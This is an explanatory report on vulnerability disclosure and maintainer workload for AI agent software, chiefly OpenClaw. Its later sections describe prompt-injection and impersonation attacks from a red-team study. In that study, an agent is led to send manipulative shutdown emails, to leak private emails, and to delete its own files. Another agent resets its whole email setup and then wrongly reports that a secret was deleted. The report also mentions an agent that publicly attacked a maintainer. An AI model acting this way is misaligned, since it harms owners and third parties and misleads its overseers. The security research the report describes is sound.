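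The model depends on how often attackers find a flaw that a researcher has just reported, which neither study measured. The duplicates in *Taking Stock* came from people who reported flaws to the maker. According to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), the value of a report depends on the chance that attackers would have used the flaw before another well-meaning finder reported it. Using duplicates to estimate how often attackers find the same flaws assumes that attackers and well-meaning finders search in similar places with similar success.

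The counts also don't fit a constant r. A constant rate that reaches Chrome's 10.2% after a year would give only 2.6% after 90 days, but the observed figures were 6.9% within the first month and 9.5% after 90 days. If attackers had found Porter's flaw at the rates observed for Chrome, 90 days of secrecy would result in about 600,000 copy-days instead of 116,000.

The way the researchers counted may explain part of this early peak. Duplicate reports stop when the maker releases a fix, so a flaw fixed in three weeks could not have a duplicate in the third month. One person connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that open-source projects might fix a flaw within seven days, leaving almost no time for a second report. That could explain why only two of the 57 OpenSSL flaws had duplicates, even though two teams found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other.

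If the early peak is real, the danger per day is highest in the first weeks after a report. For Chrome, moving a deadline from day 90 to day 30 would have reduced rediscovery by only 2.6 percentage points. A maker who fixed the flaw in the first week would have reduced it much more.

### Rediscovery since AI began finding flaws

All of these estimates predate language models that can find flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) describes "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve, and gives this as a reason for shortening the company's deadlines. Anthropic has reported thousands of flaws, so it is well placed to notice duplicates, but it did not publish the rate.

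Individual cases also suggest that flaws don't stay secret for long. Lbath and colleagues describe a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks in October 2026. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public. Two companies found the same OpenClaw flaw, described earlier, probably within a few days of each other. These cases can't establish a rate either, because people notice and write about such coincidences but not about flaws that stay secret for 90 days.

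The number of people searching for flaws has grown. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 different finders credited in CVE records in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. People who had never been credited before received 70% of the credits.

Experiments can at least test how easily one AI finds what another has found. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) took 95 flaws that an AI system built by their company, AISLE, had found in eight open-source projects. They gave ten inexpensive models the vulnerable code without describing the flaws. A model got credit only if it identified the same piece of code, the same mistake, the conditions for an attack and the resulting damage. The best model found 65 of the flaws in four attempts, and all ten together found 85. Three of the cheaper models together found 70 for $66.

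Results varied greatly by programming language. At least one model found each of the 24 flaws in JavaScript, while each model missed 9 to 12 of the 45 flaws in C. OpenClaw ships as a JavaScript package, so its flaws may be among the easier ones to find again.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reports much less success. Three other models received the files containing six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, all in low-level code. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 one and Kimi K2 none. With only six flaws, the rates are very uncertain, but they fit the poorer results for C in *HoF-Bench*.

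Both experiments specified which files the models should examine. An attacker has to choose files from the whole program and then work out which findings are real. In *HoF-Bench*, models produced roughly four separate findings for every flaw they matched. The experiments also used only flaws that AI had already found, which leaves out those that no AI can find.

They measure the chance of success per attempt, but r also depends on how many attackers try. If one scan of Porter's code had a 10% chance of finding the flaw, seven independent scans in a month would have a 52% chance. Scans with the same model will partly repeat each other, although Simecek and colleagues found that even one model often detected in one attempt what it had missed in another.

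Seven scans a month by attackers seems low for an agent as popular as OpenClaw, so a rate of 10% a year is probably too low and 50% a month is plausible. The 50% figure will remain a guess until companies such as Anthropic publish how many of the reports they receive are duplicates, and how long after the first report each duplicate arrived.

The rate of rediscovery is also likely to jump when a new model comes out, because everyone with access can then search the same popular code with the same new tool. Ozment's finders did much the same when somebody invented a new kind of attack. Other people will probably find a flaw sooner if it was first found with a model released last week than if finding it took years of specialist knowledge.

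### What a deadline does to the maker

In the harm model, the date of the fix is a given, but a deadline can change it. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu included this effect in the disclosure model described earlier. In Ozment's account of their model, a quick fix costs the maker more than a slow one, and an attacker is more likely to find the flaw the longer the maker takes.

Suppose a company can fix a flaw in 30 days, or save $50,000 by taking 120 days. The delay would cost users an expected $200,000, but the company would lose only $20,000 of business, so it prefers to wait. Then a researcher announces that the details will be published on day 45. Leaving the flaw unfixed after that would cost the company $80,000 in business, so it pays for the 30-day fix.

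In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, the best deadline is shorter than the maker would choose, even if some users never install the fix. Ozment objected that Arora, Telang and Xu had not weighed the harm of early disclosure against the actual risk of rediscovery.

They also reasoned that new products should get longer deadlines, because attackers have not yet learned how the products work. But Ozment expected new products to have more collisions, and OpenClaw's first weeks support his view. When AI can read an unfamiliar program in minutes, attackers gain little from years of experience with it.

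In a later model by Hasan Cavusoglu, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Srinivasan Raghunathan, which Ozment also describes, the best deadline depends on how hard the flaw is to fix, how dangerous it is and who uses the program. When a flaw affects several makers, no deadline can guarantee that all of them release a fix.

Landolt and colleagues study a different decision, whether an AI company should give a new model to defenders before everyone else. In their game, after the company chooses, defenders must find a flaw, then write, test and release a fix, while attackers must find the flaw and build an exploit. Once the fix is out, attackers can also work backwards from it. Each step has a weekly chance of success that depends on the AI model available.

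They estimate that a maker who already has a private report can release a fix 19 weeks before attackers have an exploit if both use GPT-4o, an older model, but only one day before if both use Claude Mythos Preview. With GPT-4o, attackers need an average of 39 weeks to find a flaw and build an exploit, and the maker needs about 20 weeks to write, test and release the fix. With Claude Mythos Preview, both need about seven weeks.

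These rates are estimates that Landolt and colleagues got by having a language model play five security experts and work from benchmark scores. OpenClaw's maintainers released a fix in half a week, so the seven weeks are clearly wrong for some projects. The direction is more believable. AI speeds up attackers' search for flaws, and the slowness of that search used to protect makers. A maker who has received a report doesn't need to search, so AI can help only by speeding up the repair.

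In the game, attack frequency rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview when attackers and defenders get each new model at the same time. Giving defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks early brings the frequency back to 0.27. This head start works like a disclosure window for the model itself, but it protects only makers who have early access.

In the game, fast installation also discourages attackers from reverse-engineering a fix to find the flaw. They stop if at least 45% of copies receive the fix each week, but they have good reason to continue at 11%, the weekly rate that Landolt and colleagues took from industry data.

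### Unequal copies and growing numbers

The harm model assumes that attackers become experts on the day the fix is released. If they instead needed an average of 24 days to work out the flaw from the fix, as estimated for Mythos Preview in the game, the harm after release would fall from 2.0 million copy-days to 0.92 million with a 14-day half-life. But that estimate is for a single attacker, and the fastest of many will need less time.

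The model also assumes that one attacker who knows the flaw can do as much harm as thousands. Rescorla separated secret from public attacks because a small group can't reach as many victims, and risks exposing its method if it tries. If a small group could attack only one copy in ten, 37 days of secrecy at the higher rate would result in 120,000 copy-days instead of 1.2 million, and the patch gap would again contribute more than the secrecy. This correction matters less for a flaw that a program can exploit automatically on every exposed copy.

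Some copies also give an intruder more to steal than others. Rescorla expected attackers to prefer valuable targets, and the owners of those targets to install fixes sooner. Suppose a tenth of the copies hold nine tenths of everything worth stealing. If their owners update with a half-life of two days and everyone else with a half-life of 14, the harm after release is a quarter of the estimate from counting copies alone. If the two half-lives are swapped, the harm is four times that estimate. Companies usually protect their important servers best, but people who give Porter all their passwords may be the least inclined to read security notices.

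Some owners never update, so a half-life is a poor measure for them. If 10% of Porter's owners never install the fix, their copies add 3.65 million copy-days in the first year. That is more than the combined total from a 37-day fix at the higher rate and a 14-day half-life. These owners need an automatic update or a reason to switch the program off.

The least realistic assumption for a viral agent is a fixed number of copies. With 100,000 copies throughout, rediscovery at 50% a month and a half-life of 14 days, the total harm is about 2.0 million copy-days if the fix comes on day 2 and 3.2 million if it comes on day 37. If Porter instead grows at a steady percentage from 1,000 copies to 100,000 over those 37 days, fewer than 1,300 copies need repair on day 2, and a fix then keeps the total harm to about 26,000 copy-days. By day 37, 100,000 copies need repair, and the total harm is 2.4 million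 copy-days.

An early fix therefore reduces the harm by about a third when the number of copies stays constant, and by about 99% when the program is growing this fast. Most of the benefit goes to people who install Porter after day 2 and never receive the flawed version. They benefit only if the download they find is the fixed version, which was not always the case with OpenClaw.

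## Can volunteer maintainers keep up with the reports?

Volunteers working alone could not keep up with the reports about OpenClaw. The project coped because companies lent it engineers, a foundation took on staff, and the maintainers learned to reject bad reports quickly. Most of this help arrived weeks or months after the first serious flaw. Smaller projects that build tools for agents get less help, and some leave publicly known flaws unfixed for months.

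### Twelve reports a day

Anyone who finds a flaw in a project on GitHub can file a private draft advisory, which the maintainers later publish or close. OpenClaw reports in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* that 1,309 of these were filed for its project between 10 January and 30 April 2026, about 12 a day. By then, the maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid.

Christopher Robinson, technology chief of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* that a popular open-source project used to get two or three reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. By that estimate, OpenClaw was getting about 30 times the usual load of a popular project. OpenClaw itself was part of the cause, because almost anyone can set up such an agent to search other people's code and send in reports without supervision.

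Robinson spoke of two to eight hours of unplanned work per report. At that rate, OpenClaw's reports would have kept four to 17 people busy full-time for 16 weeks. The upper figure is surely too high, since a maintainer can dismiss an obviously wrong report in minutes. But even four people's full-time work is a lot for volunteers to take on. In *How I Accidentally Ended Up Helping Secure OpenClaw* (Jesse, 2026), a maintainer puts the core team at 15 to 20 people in May, many with day jobs, and writes that Steinberger often worked more than 18 hours at a stretch.

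Of the 109 reports marked critical, the maintainers closed 95 (87%) as invalid, compared with 54% of the rest. The true difference may be smaller. If maintainers lowered the severity of real flaws before publishing them, the reports still marked critical would include a larger share of invalid ones. The maintainers also judged validity by their own rules. For example, they rejected reports that amounted to "the agent runs commands" because the program is meant to run commands.

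### What one report demands

Suppose a stranger tells Porter's programmer that a calendar invitation can make Porter run a command. The programmer first has to reproduce the attack by installing the version named in the report, copying the reported settings and following the steps. If a step is missing, the programmer has to ask the stranger for it. Robinson told Axios that many people who now send reports can't answer such questions, which suggests that an AI tool did the work.

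Next, the programmer decides whether Porter broke its own rules or only did what its owner allowed. OpenClaw's instructions for this decision, in skills.sh's *Security Triage*, let maintainers close a report only if it duplicates an earlier one, doesn't match how the released program behaves, falls outside the security policy, or describes a flaw they fixed before any affected version came out. A report stays open if the latest release still has the flaw, even if maintainers have corrected the main code. That would have applied to CVE-2026-25253 during the 32 hours between its correction and the Mac release.

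Writing the fix can take longer than either step, and one fix may not be enough. OpenClaw has a filter that tries to judge from a command's text whether the agent may run it. But the same command can be written in many ways. For example, some programs accept shortened option names, which a filter looking for the full name misses. Suwansathit and colleagues traced a large family of flaws to the decision to rely on the command's text. Advisories about the filter rose from 46 in their February count to 77 in mid-April, because blocking one form of a command doesn't block the others.

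The programmer then has to test the fix, since it may break something owners rely on. The OpenClaw project admits that some of its fixes take features away from ordinary users, mainly to stop attacks that threaten people who share an agent. After testing, the programmer releases a new version, works out which old versions are dangerous and writes the advisory.

Security reports compete with other work. By Jesse's count in May, OpenClaw also had about 4,000 open issues and 4,000 open pull requests, and AI had written almost all of its code. According to MEXC's *OpenClaw founder rips into ‘mess’ of GitHub’s security vulnerability reporting*, Steinberger also complained that GitHub's reporting tool let only a project's administrators see the reports, which made it hard to divide them among a team. He said the tool also gave agents too little access to help.

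### Why counts of OpenClaw's flaws differ

Researchers and security companies give very different totals for OpenClaw's flaws. Much of the difference comes from counting on different dates, because the maintainers were publishing several advisories a day. The sources also counted different sets of advisories. Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, used the list on the project's page. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, started with every published advisory but could study only those with a traceable fix and code they could scan. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) counted only advisories that GitHub's staff had reviewed.

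| Date in 2026 | Source | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Gooding | Advisories on the project's page | 255 |
| 15 April | Suwansathit and colleagues | Advisories since 31 January | 470 |
| 30 April | OpenClaw | Published advisories | 535 |
| 15 May | Zhang and colleagues | Published advisories | 602 |
| 15 May | Zhang and colleagues | Advisories with a traceable fix and usable code | 446 |
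| 23 September | *Agents on the Patch Path* | Advisories reviewed by GitHub | 629 |

Other lists are much shorter. Li and colleagues cite trackers with just over 100 advisories and just over ten CVE numbers for about the first five months. The security company Corgea lists 100 entries but labels some of them as duplicates.

A tracker that relies on CVE numbers will miss most of OpenClaw's early flaws. In March, VulnCheck listed 170 advisories that had no CVE number and offered to look into assigning numbers. Gooding reports that one maintainer didn't answer and another wrote that GitHub's own identifiers were "fine at this stage, thanks." The CVE Program's organisers also objected to a request for so many flaws at once. Skipping the CVE number saves a maintainer paperwork and matters little to an owner at home, who has no scanner, but many companies find dangerous software with scanners that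 look only for CVE numbers.

The dated totals also provide a rough check on OpenClaw's statement that reports had dropped significantly by the end of April. The maintainers published 12 or 13 advisories a day in the second half of February, about five a day from March to mid-April, and just over four a day in the month after that, so most of the decline came early. The September total can't show whether the decline continued, because GitHub may not have reviewed every advisory by then.

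The rise in advisories also extends beyond OpenClaw, which accounts for only 6% of the 10,492 reviewed advisories added to GitHub's database in 2026 up to 23 September. The database gained fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years.

### Paying for reports, and paying nothing

In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws. He estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate, and described the "serious mental toll" of handling the rest. After a month, according to Axios, he began accepting reports again through the company HackerOne, but without rewards.

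Ending payments for reports removes one reason to send careless ones. But OpenClaw never paid for reports and still got 12 a day, which OpenClaw attributes to reputation, since a CVE in such a famous program is "a career trophy". Its reports were also valid far more often than curl's, with 41% leading to a published advisory. People have searched curl for flaws for decades, so the obvious ones are probably gone, while a new agent still has plenty.

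Some automated reporters also react badly when a maintainer rejects their submissions. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python library Matplotlib, rejected a submission because the project didn't accept work from AI agents. An agent then allegedly published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of ego and insecurity, and apologised the next day.

Accurate reports can overwhelm maintainers too. Axios reported that Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries in early tests. Maintainers have to deal with every flaw that somebody reports, and they had fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws in the large batches that Lbath and colleagues examined.

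Anthropic offers a free scanner that sends maintainers a proposed fix with each report, according to Gooding (2026) in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*. A good proposal makes the fix quicker to write, but someone still has to check, test and release it.

### How long smaller agent projects take

The best figures for less famous projects are for MCP servers. These programs offer language models outside tools, such as database search or folder reading, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the US National Vulnerability Database and public reports on GitHub to collect 53 flaws in 45 servers.

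By the end of the study, maintainers had fixed 41 of the 53 flaws, in an average of 37.3 days. The other 12 had been public for an average of 92.3 days. Maintainers had responded to reports of nine of these without fixing them, and nobody had responded about the other three (5.7% of the sample). Across all 53, the average time without a fix was already about 50 days, and it was still rising because 12 flaws remained unfixed.

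Shi and colleagues count time from the first public report, so attackers could read about each flaw throughout that time. In the earlier model of harm, the flaw was secret until it was fixed, and a fix on day 37 meant between 20,000 and 1.2 million copy-days of harm to Porter's owners. If the report is public from the start, the harm is 3.7 million copy-days, however unlikely attackers were to find the flaw themselves.

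The sample is small, and one very slow project can pull up an average. It also leaves out privately reported flaws that never became public, which may include many that maintainers ignored. The repairs were substantial, changing an average of 203.6 lines of code in three or four files. Attackers could still exploit four of the 41 flaws after the repair.

One server, Markdownify, turned web pages into text and could be made to fetch private pages from the machine it ran on. Its maintainer added a check on the address, but a user soon pointed out that the check was easy to bypass.

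As a stopgap, Shi and colleagues propose rewriting each tool's description to warn the language model about dangerous requests, and having the model reconsider each use of the tool. In their tests with GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate from 63.89% to 0.13%. An owner could add such a warning before any fix exists. But the tests cover only attacks that pass through the model, and someone who can reach the server directly can ignore the description.

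Older studies of open-source software show that volunteers can fix flaws quickly. Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, cite a median of 11 days from report to fix for npm packages, but about two months for Python packages. They also examined a sample of 94 flaws that were officially recorded at least a year after their first trace appeared. Where they could date the steps, the median fix took nine days, but the median wait for public disclosure was 619 days. Many maintainers had fixed the flaw without telling anyone, so users had no particular reason to install the fix. Others had misjudged how serious the flaw was or stopped maintaining the project.

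*A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers* (2024) surveyed 80 maintainers and interviewed 22, and found that the lack of automation for handling flaws was among their biggest difficulties. Some maintainers ignored reports or let people report flaws in public, even though their projects had been vulnerable before.

### What helped OpenClaw

The easiest improvement was a written policy. In its February *Security Policy* (2026), OpenClaw asked for the steps to reproduce a flaw, its impact and, if possible, a small demonstration. A later version required eight items, including a demonstrated impact and advice on how to fix the flaw, and put reports that lacked them further back in the queue. The project also wrote down whom the agent is supposed to trust, so a maintainer could close a mistaken report by pointing to a rule instead of arguing the case again. Under the stricter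 requirements, a beginner who finds a serious flaw but can't suggest a fix may have to wait.

Automation also helped, but it created more work. OpenClaw uses a tool called ClawSweeper to sort issues and pull requests, and several scanners to check new code. Zhang and colleagues tested two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, on 217 published OpenClaw flaws. With their standard rules, the two together flagged the right file in only 31% of cases. With rules written for agents, Semgrep alone flagged it in 67% of cases and CodeQL in 75%. But when the researchers ran these rules on OpenClaw's current code and checked 50 of the warnings by hand, only six were right, so a maintainer who relied on the rules would still have to sort through false reports.

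The same thing happened on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for skills. In one month, its team closed more than 700 moderation issues, and around 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious.

Adding people made the largest visible difference. Steinberger joined OpenAI on 14 February, and SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI agreed to support a new OpenClaw Foundation with money and technical help. Atlassian, a software company, assigned Jesse to the project full-time in April. Tencent added full-time maintainers, and NVIDIA contributed engineering time. Steinberger used to make every release alone but now shares the job with a foundation employee.

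Trail of Bits, a security company, later audited the code under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source projects. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's own account, lists 24 confirmed flaws, of which two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. The project has released fixes for all that needed one. Several arose because the agent checked a permission at the start of a task and didn't check again when the owner withdrew it. The audit shows that many flaws remained even after more than 600 advisories, although the lack of any critical ones is encouraging.

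OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that engineers in this programme check each finding before a maintainer sees it and help write the fix. That removes most of the burden Robinson described. One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits said the programme found nine new flaws in four days, and that its reports were better than any others the project had received that year. The company chose which comments to publish, so this is weak evidence of how maintainers in general feel about the programme.

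### Could an unknown project get the same help?

A little-known project can copy OpenClaw's policy and report-sorting instructions at no cost on the day it starts, but it will have more trouble getting engineers. Some of the companies that helped OpenClaw use it in their own business, and few would lend staff to a program they have never heard of.

Some programmes support less famous projects. The GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, in which OpenClaw took part, has given 188 projects training, expert advice and $10,000 each, according to Plushcap's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*. GitHub announced another $5.5 million in funding and computing credits in *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. Patch the Planet reached 19 projects in its first week and produced 64 pull requests, but Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026)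 describes its targets as critical open-source software, a description that does not fit a new hobby project.

If a maintainer's time is worth $100 an hour, $10,000 pays for 100 hours, enough to handle between 12 and 50 reports at Robinson's rate. That would last one to four years for a quiet project that gets one report a month, but only one to four days at OpenClaw's rate. If an agent goes viral, its reports can rise from one a month to OpenClaw's rate within a week, while the fund's programme runs for a year.

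Help can arrive late, as it did for OpenClaw. Ethiack reported the flaw behind CVE-2026-25253 on 26 January. OpenAI's support followed in February, the Atlassian engineer in April and the results of the audit in September. Smaller agent projects can't count on attackers overlooking them while they wait for help, since somebody was scanning for PraisonAI's flaw within four hours of the advisory. James Ranson, who maintains a small project called Trickster, told Axios that maintainers like him were "just praying" not to be the next target of the automated reports.

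### Credit for finding and credit for fixing

Steinberger argues that "the security industry rewards disclosure, not repair", and that someone who finds and fixes a flaw should get more credit than someone who files a frightening report. GitHub's records support part of the complaint. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted the credits in 23,563 reviewed advisories and found 2,086 for reporting a flaw, 616 for finding one and only 602 for developing the fix. Another 5,610 went to analysts, who confirm that a flaw is real. Someone had to write every fix, so most of the people who did got no credit in these records.

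Credit for reporting also attracts people who want to look experienced. OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that strangers copied other people's pull requests to raise their count of accepted contributions, which the project had treated as a sign that someone could be trusted. The maintainers now look for evidence of thought and testing, such as screenshots or a transcript of the conversation in which an AI agent wrote the code.

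Researchers answer that users were at risk before anyone reported a flaw. A very large number of people had already installed OpenClaw by the time Steinberger told OX that it was a hobby. Fort writes in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that spending on the security of such tools lags years behind their use. His company, AISLE, disclosed 15 flaws in OpenClaw, all of which now have fixes. AISLE sells automated flaw-finding, so it gains from the publicity, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives.

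The two complaints are compatible. A valid report helps users even if its sender can't write a fix, but it helps them sooner if it includes one, as Ethiack's did. More credit for fixes would probably encourage some finders to write them too, but only a maintainer can release them. Segal and colleagues found that the people credited with fixes had a median of 93.5 followers on GitHub, compared with 16 for those who reported flaws, probably because projects let only people they know change sensitive code. A stranger with an AI tool can become productive at finding flaws in an afternoon, but a maintainer needs much longer to decide whether to trust that person with the next release.

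## Which agent failures count as vulnerabilities, and who can fix them?

An agent failure counts as a vulnerability if someone, or the agent itself, gets past a limit that the software was supposed to enforce. The maintainer can usually fix it. But an agent can also obey a stranger's email, or run a malicious add-on that its owner installed, while its code works as written. In those cases, someone other than the maintainer may have to act, and keeping the problem secret may not protect anyone.

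| Failure | Who can act | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code flaw | The maintainer releases a fix | Copies that owners haven't updated |
| Unsafe default setting | The maintainer changes the default, or the owner changes the setting | Existing copies that keep the old setting |
| Prompt injection | Maintainers, model companies and owners can limit it, but nobody can remove it | Other wordings, and other products with the same weakness |
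| Malicious skill | The marketplace removes it | Installed copies, and any malware they brought in |
| Stolen credentials | The owner replaces them | Whatever the thief has already taken |

### Code flaws and unsafe defaults

OpenClaw lets the agent change some of its own settings, but not those that protect the owner from the agent. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) describes a high-severity flaw in the check that enforces this. The check relied on a list of forbidden settings, which was evidently incomplete. Version 2026.4.23 instead uses a short list of permitted settings, such as the choice of model, and rejects changes to any others.

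A disclosure window suits this kind of flaw, because the maintainers can write the fix before attackers learn which settings the list missed.

Unsafe defaults, by contrast, are often public from the start. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the agent by default runs commands on the owner's computer without asking for approval. The project calls this an intentional choice for a single trusted user. According to its security policy, the sandbox, an isolated environment that would confine those commands, is also off by default.

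A documented default is already public, so a researcher who objects to one would only delay the warning by waiting 90 days. Owners who hear about the setting can change it the same day. Secrecy helps only if attackers haven't noticed the default. They may not have noticed the OpenClaw gateway's old default, which admitted anyone if the owner had set no password. Copies without the January correction kept that default.

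An update may leave an unsafe setting in place. Suppose Porter, the imaginary agent, saves "ask before running commands: no" in a file when an owner installs it. If the programmer later changes the default to "yes", new owners get the safer setting, but existing copies may still use the saved "no". To change those copies, the programmer would have to overwrite the saved setting, which could break tasks that run at night, or ask each owner to confirm the change.

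### Why nobody can fully fix prompt injection

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a shop's website can send its database a fixed command and send the name a customer typed separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text. A label such as "this part is from a stranger" is just more text in that sequence, and the model may ignore it.

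In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) call prompt injection a structural feature of AI agents rather than a fixable bug. They demonstrated it on an OpenClaw agent named Ash, which helped run a Discord server. A researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded the agent to help write a "constitution" for the server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document on the website that hosted it.

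The researcher then added "holidays" to the constitution. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down, and it sent one of them a manipulative email to try to do so. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server when asked to enforce it. Ash gave another agent the link without being told to, which could have spread the researcher's instructions further.

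The owner could delete the link, and the maintainers could stop the agent from loading instructions from outside documents. Neither change would prevent a stranger from putting a command in an email. Model companies can help by training their models to refuse suspicious instructions. In other tests by Shapira and colleagues, an agent refused commands hidden in encoded text, a picture and more than 14 variations of a fake system message. The constitution was harder to recognize as an attack than these because it looked like a reasonable set of rules for a chat server.

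A disclosure window can protect owners from one particular attack. If a calendar invitation can make Porter email private files to a stranger, the programmer can block emails to unknown addresses before the flaw is made public. But researchers had publicly described the general technique by 2022, and a reworded invitation may make Porter do something the programmer didn't block. The same text may also work on other agents, whose makers would all need time to respond.

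OpenClaw's documentation accepts that the model can be manipulated and recommends limiting the damage. It advises owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then restrict where it can act and which tools it can use. This is sound advice, but every restriction also stops the agent from doing some of what people installed it to do.

### When is a failure "by design"?

OpenClaw publishes a list of findings that it doesn't treat as vulnerabilities. The list includes prompt injection that doesn't get past a permission check, a login or the sandbox, and attacks between users who share an agent. The maintainers closed many reports as invalid, some of them because of rules like these.

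OpenClaw counts prompt injection as a vulnerability when it defeats a safeguard, as the settings flaw fixed in version 2026.4.23 shows. Only the owner could reach the vulnerable function directly, so an outsider would have had to go through the model. The maintainers still rated the flaw as high severity, because OpenClaw treats the model as untrusted and the safeguard was there to restrain it.

This rule is workable for maintainers, who can repair a safeguard but not the model. But it could mislead anyone who compares products by their number of advisories. An agent with no safeguards has none for an attacker to defeat, so it could receive fewer advisories than a competitor that has them.

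The rule also limits what we can learn from the advisories. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 advisories published by mid-April by the part of OpenClaw they affected. The gateway accounted for 121, the connections to messaging services for 119, plugins and skills for 28, and the text that the model reads for only 11. Those 11 don't measure how often prompt injection harms owners, because the project closes most reports of prompt injection without an advisory.

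OpenClaw makes these exclusions because it holds that one trusted person, or a team whose members trust each other, should control each installation. Anyone who can message an agent shares its power to use tools. According to the documentation, most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

### What "Agents of Chaos" tested

Shapira and colleagues tested what happens when people who don't trust each other share agents. In February 2026, they set up six OpenClaw agents on rented virtual machines, which they kept separate from their own computers. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory and access to Discord. They could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights.

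For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. Each agent had an owner, but most of the researchers who tested it had no authority over it. The study describes 11 cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents largely resisted.

Several agents gave private information to people who had no right to it. One agent, Ash, sent someone other than its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a social security number. When a researcher instead asked for the whole email containing it, Jarvis sent the email, including the social security number and a bank account number.

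A researcher also took over Ash by pretending to be its owner. Ash detected the impersonation when the researcher changed their display name in a channel where the two had already talked, because Discord gives each user a permanent ID. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the owner's name, Ash accepted them as the owner. The researcher then got Ash to delete its memory and configuration files and reassign administrative access.

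OpenClaw's own code had a similar weakness. Suwansathit and colleagues found that its connections to messaging services repeatedly decided who was allowed in by checking names or other details that users can change. Maintainers can fix such a check and publish an advisory, but they can't correct a model's judgement in the same way. Shapira and colleagues do suggest that putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions would help on Discord.

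Some agents did damage while trying to help. A researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so after the researcher approved the step twice, it reset its whole email setup. Ash then reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message in the mailbox on the email provider's website. In another case, two agents replied to each other for at least nine days because someone who was not their owner asked them to.

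The agents did better when a request looked clearly wrong. One refused to send an email with a forged sender. Another refused to edit a bank account number in stored emails, even though it could access the files. One agent warned another that a researcher had been asking both for similar access, and the two agreed to be more careful.

The study doesn't measure how common any of these failures are. Its purpose was to find examples, and 20 determined researchers will find more failures than an ordinary owner would encounter in two weeks.

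### Were the safeguards switched off?

In OpenClaw's reply to the study, Steinberger objected that the researchers had given the agents administrator rights and broad access to commands, disabled the guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as if every user would get them. He also argued that the failures between users followed from OpenClaw's design, which is meant for one trusted person per agent.

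The first version of the study mentioned the unrestricted access and administrator rights but didn't say that these departed from OpenClaw's defaults. Shapira and colleagues say so in a revised version. They also acknowledge that they didn't follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which untrusted people should not have direct access to an agent through Discord. They now describe their setup as a "homebrewed" system with many agents and users.

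The correction matters most for the cases in which strangers gave orders on Discord, because an owner who follows the documentation would not have let them in. The sandbox part of the objection is much weaker, since the sandbox is off by default under OpenClaw's own policy. Current copies also run commands without approval by default, though that may have been different in February. An owner who accepts the default settings therefore has some of the same exposure as the agents in the study.

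Email is the harder problem for OpenClaw's position. Even if an agent has only one owner, anyone who knows its address can email it. The secret that led Ash to reset its email arrived by email. In another test, a researcher sent about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 MB each until the mail server stopped working. If everyone who can message an agent shares its authority, then anyone who can email an agent that acts on its owner's mail, including a spammer, has that authority too.

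An owner can limit the agent to approved senders, but then it can't handle a first email from a new customer. OpenClaw is right that its maintainers can't patch this, but owners still face the risk, as Shapira and colleagues point out. An owner who looks only for advisories won't hear about it.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

A malicious skill can do harm without exploiting a flaw, because the agent's owner chooses to install it. In early February 2026, the security company Koi used an OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on the ClawHub marketplace. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. A Koi researcher checked every finding, which should have removed most false alarms but doesn't reveal how many malicious skills the audit missed.

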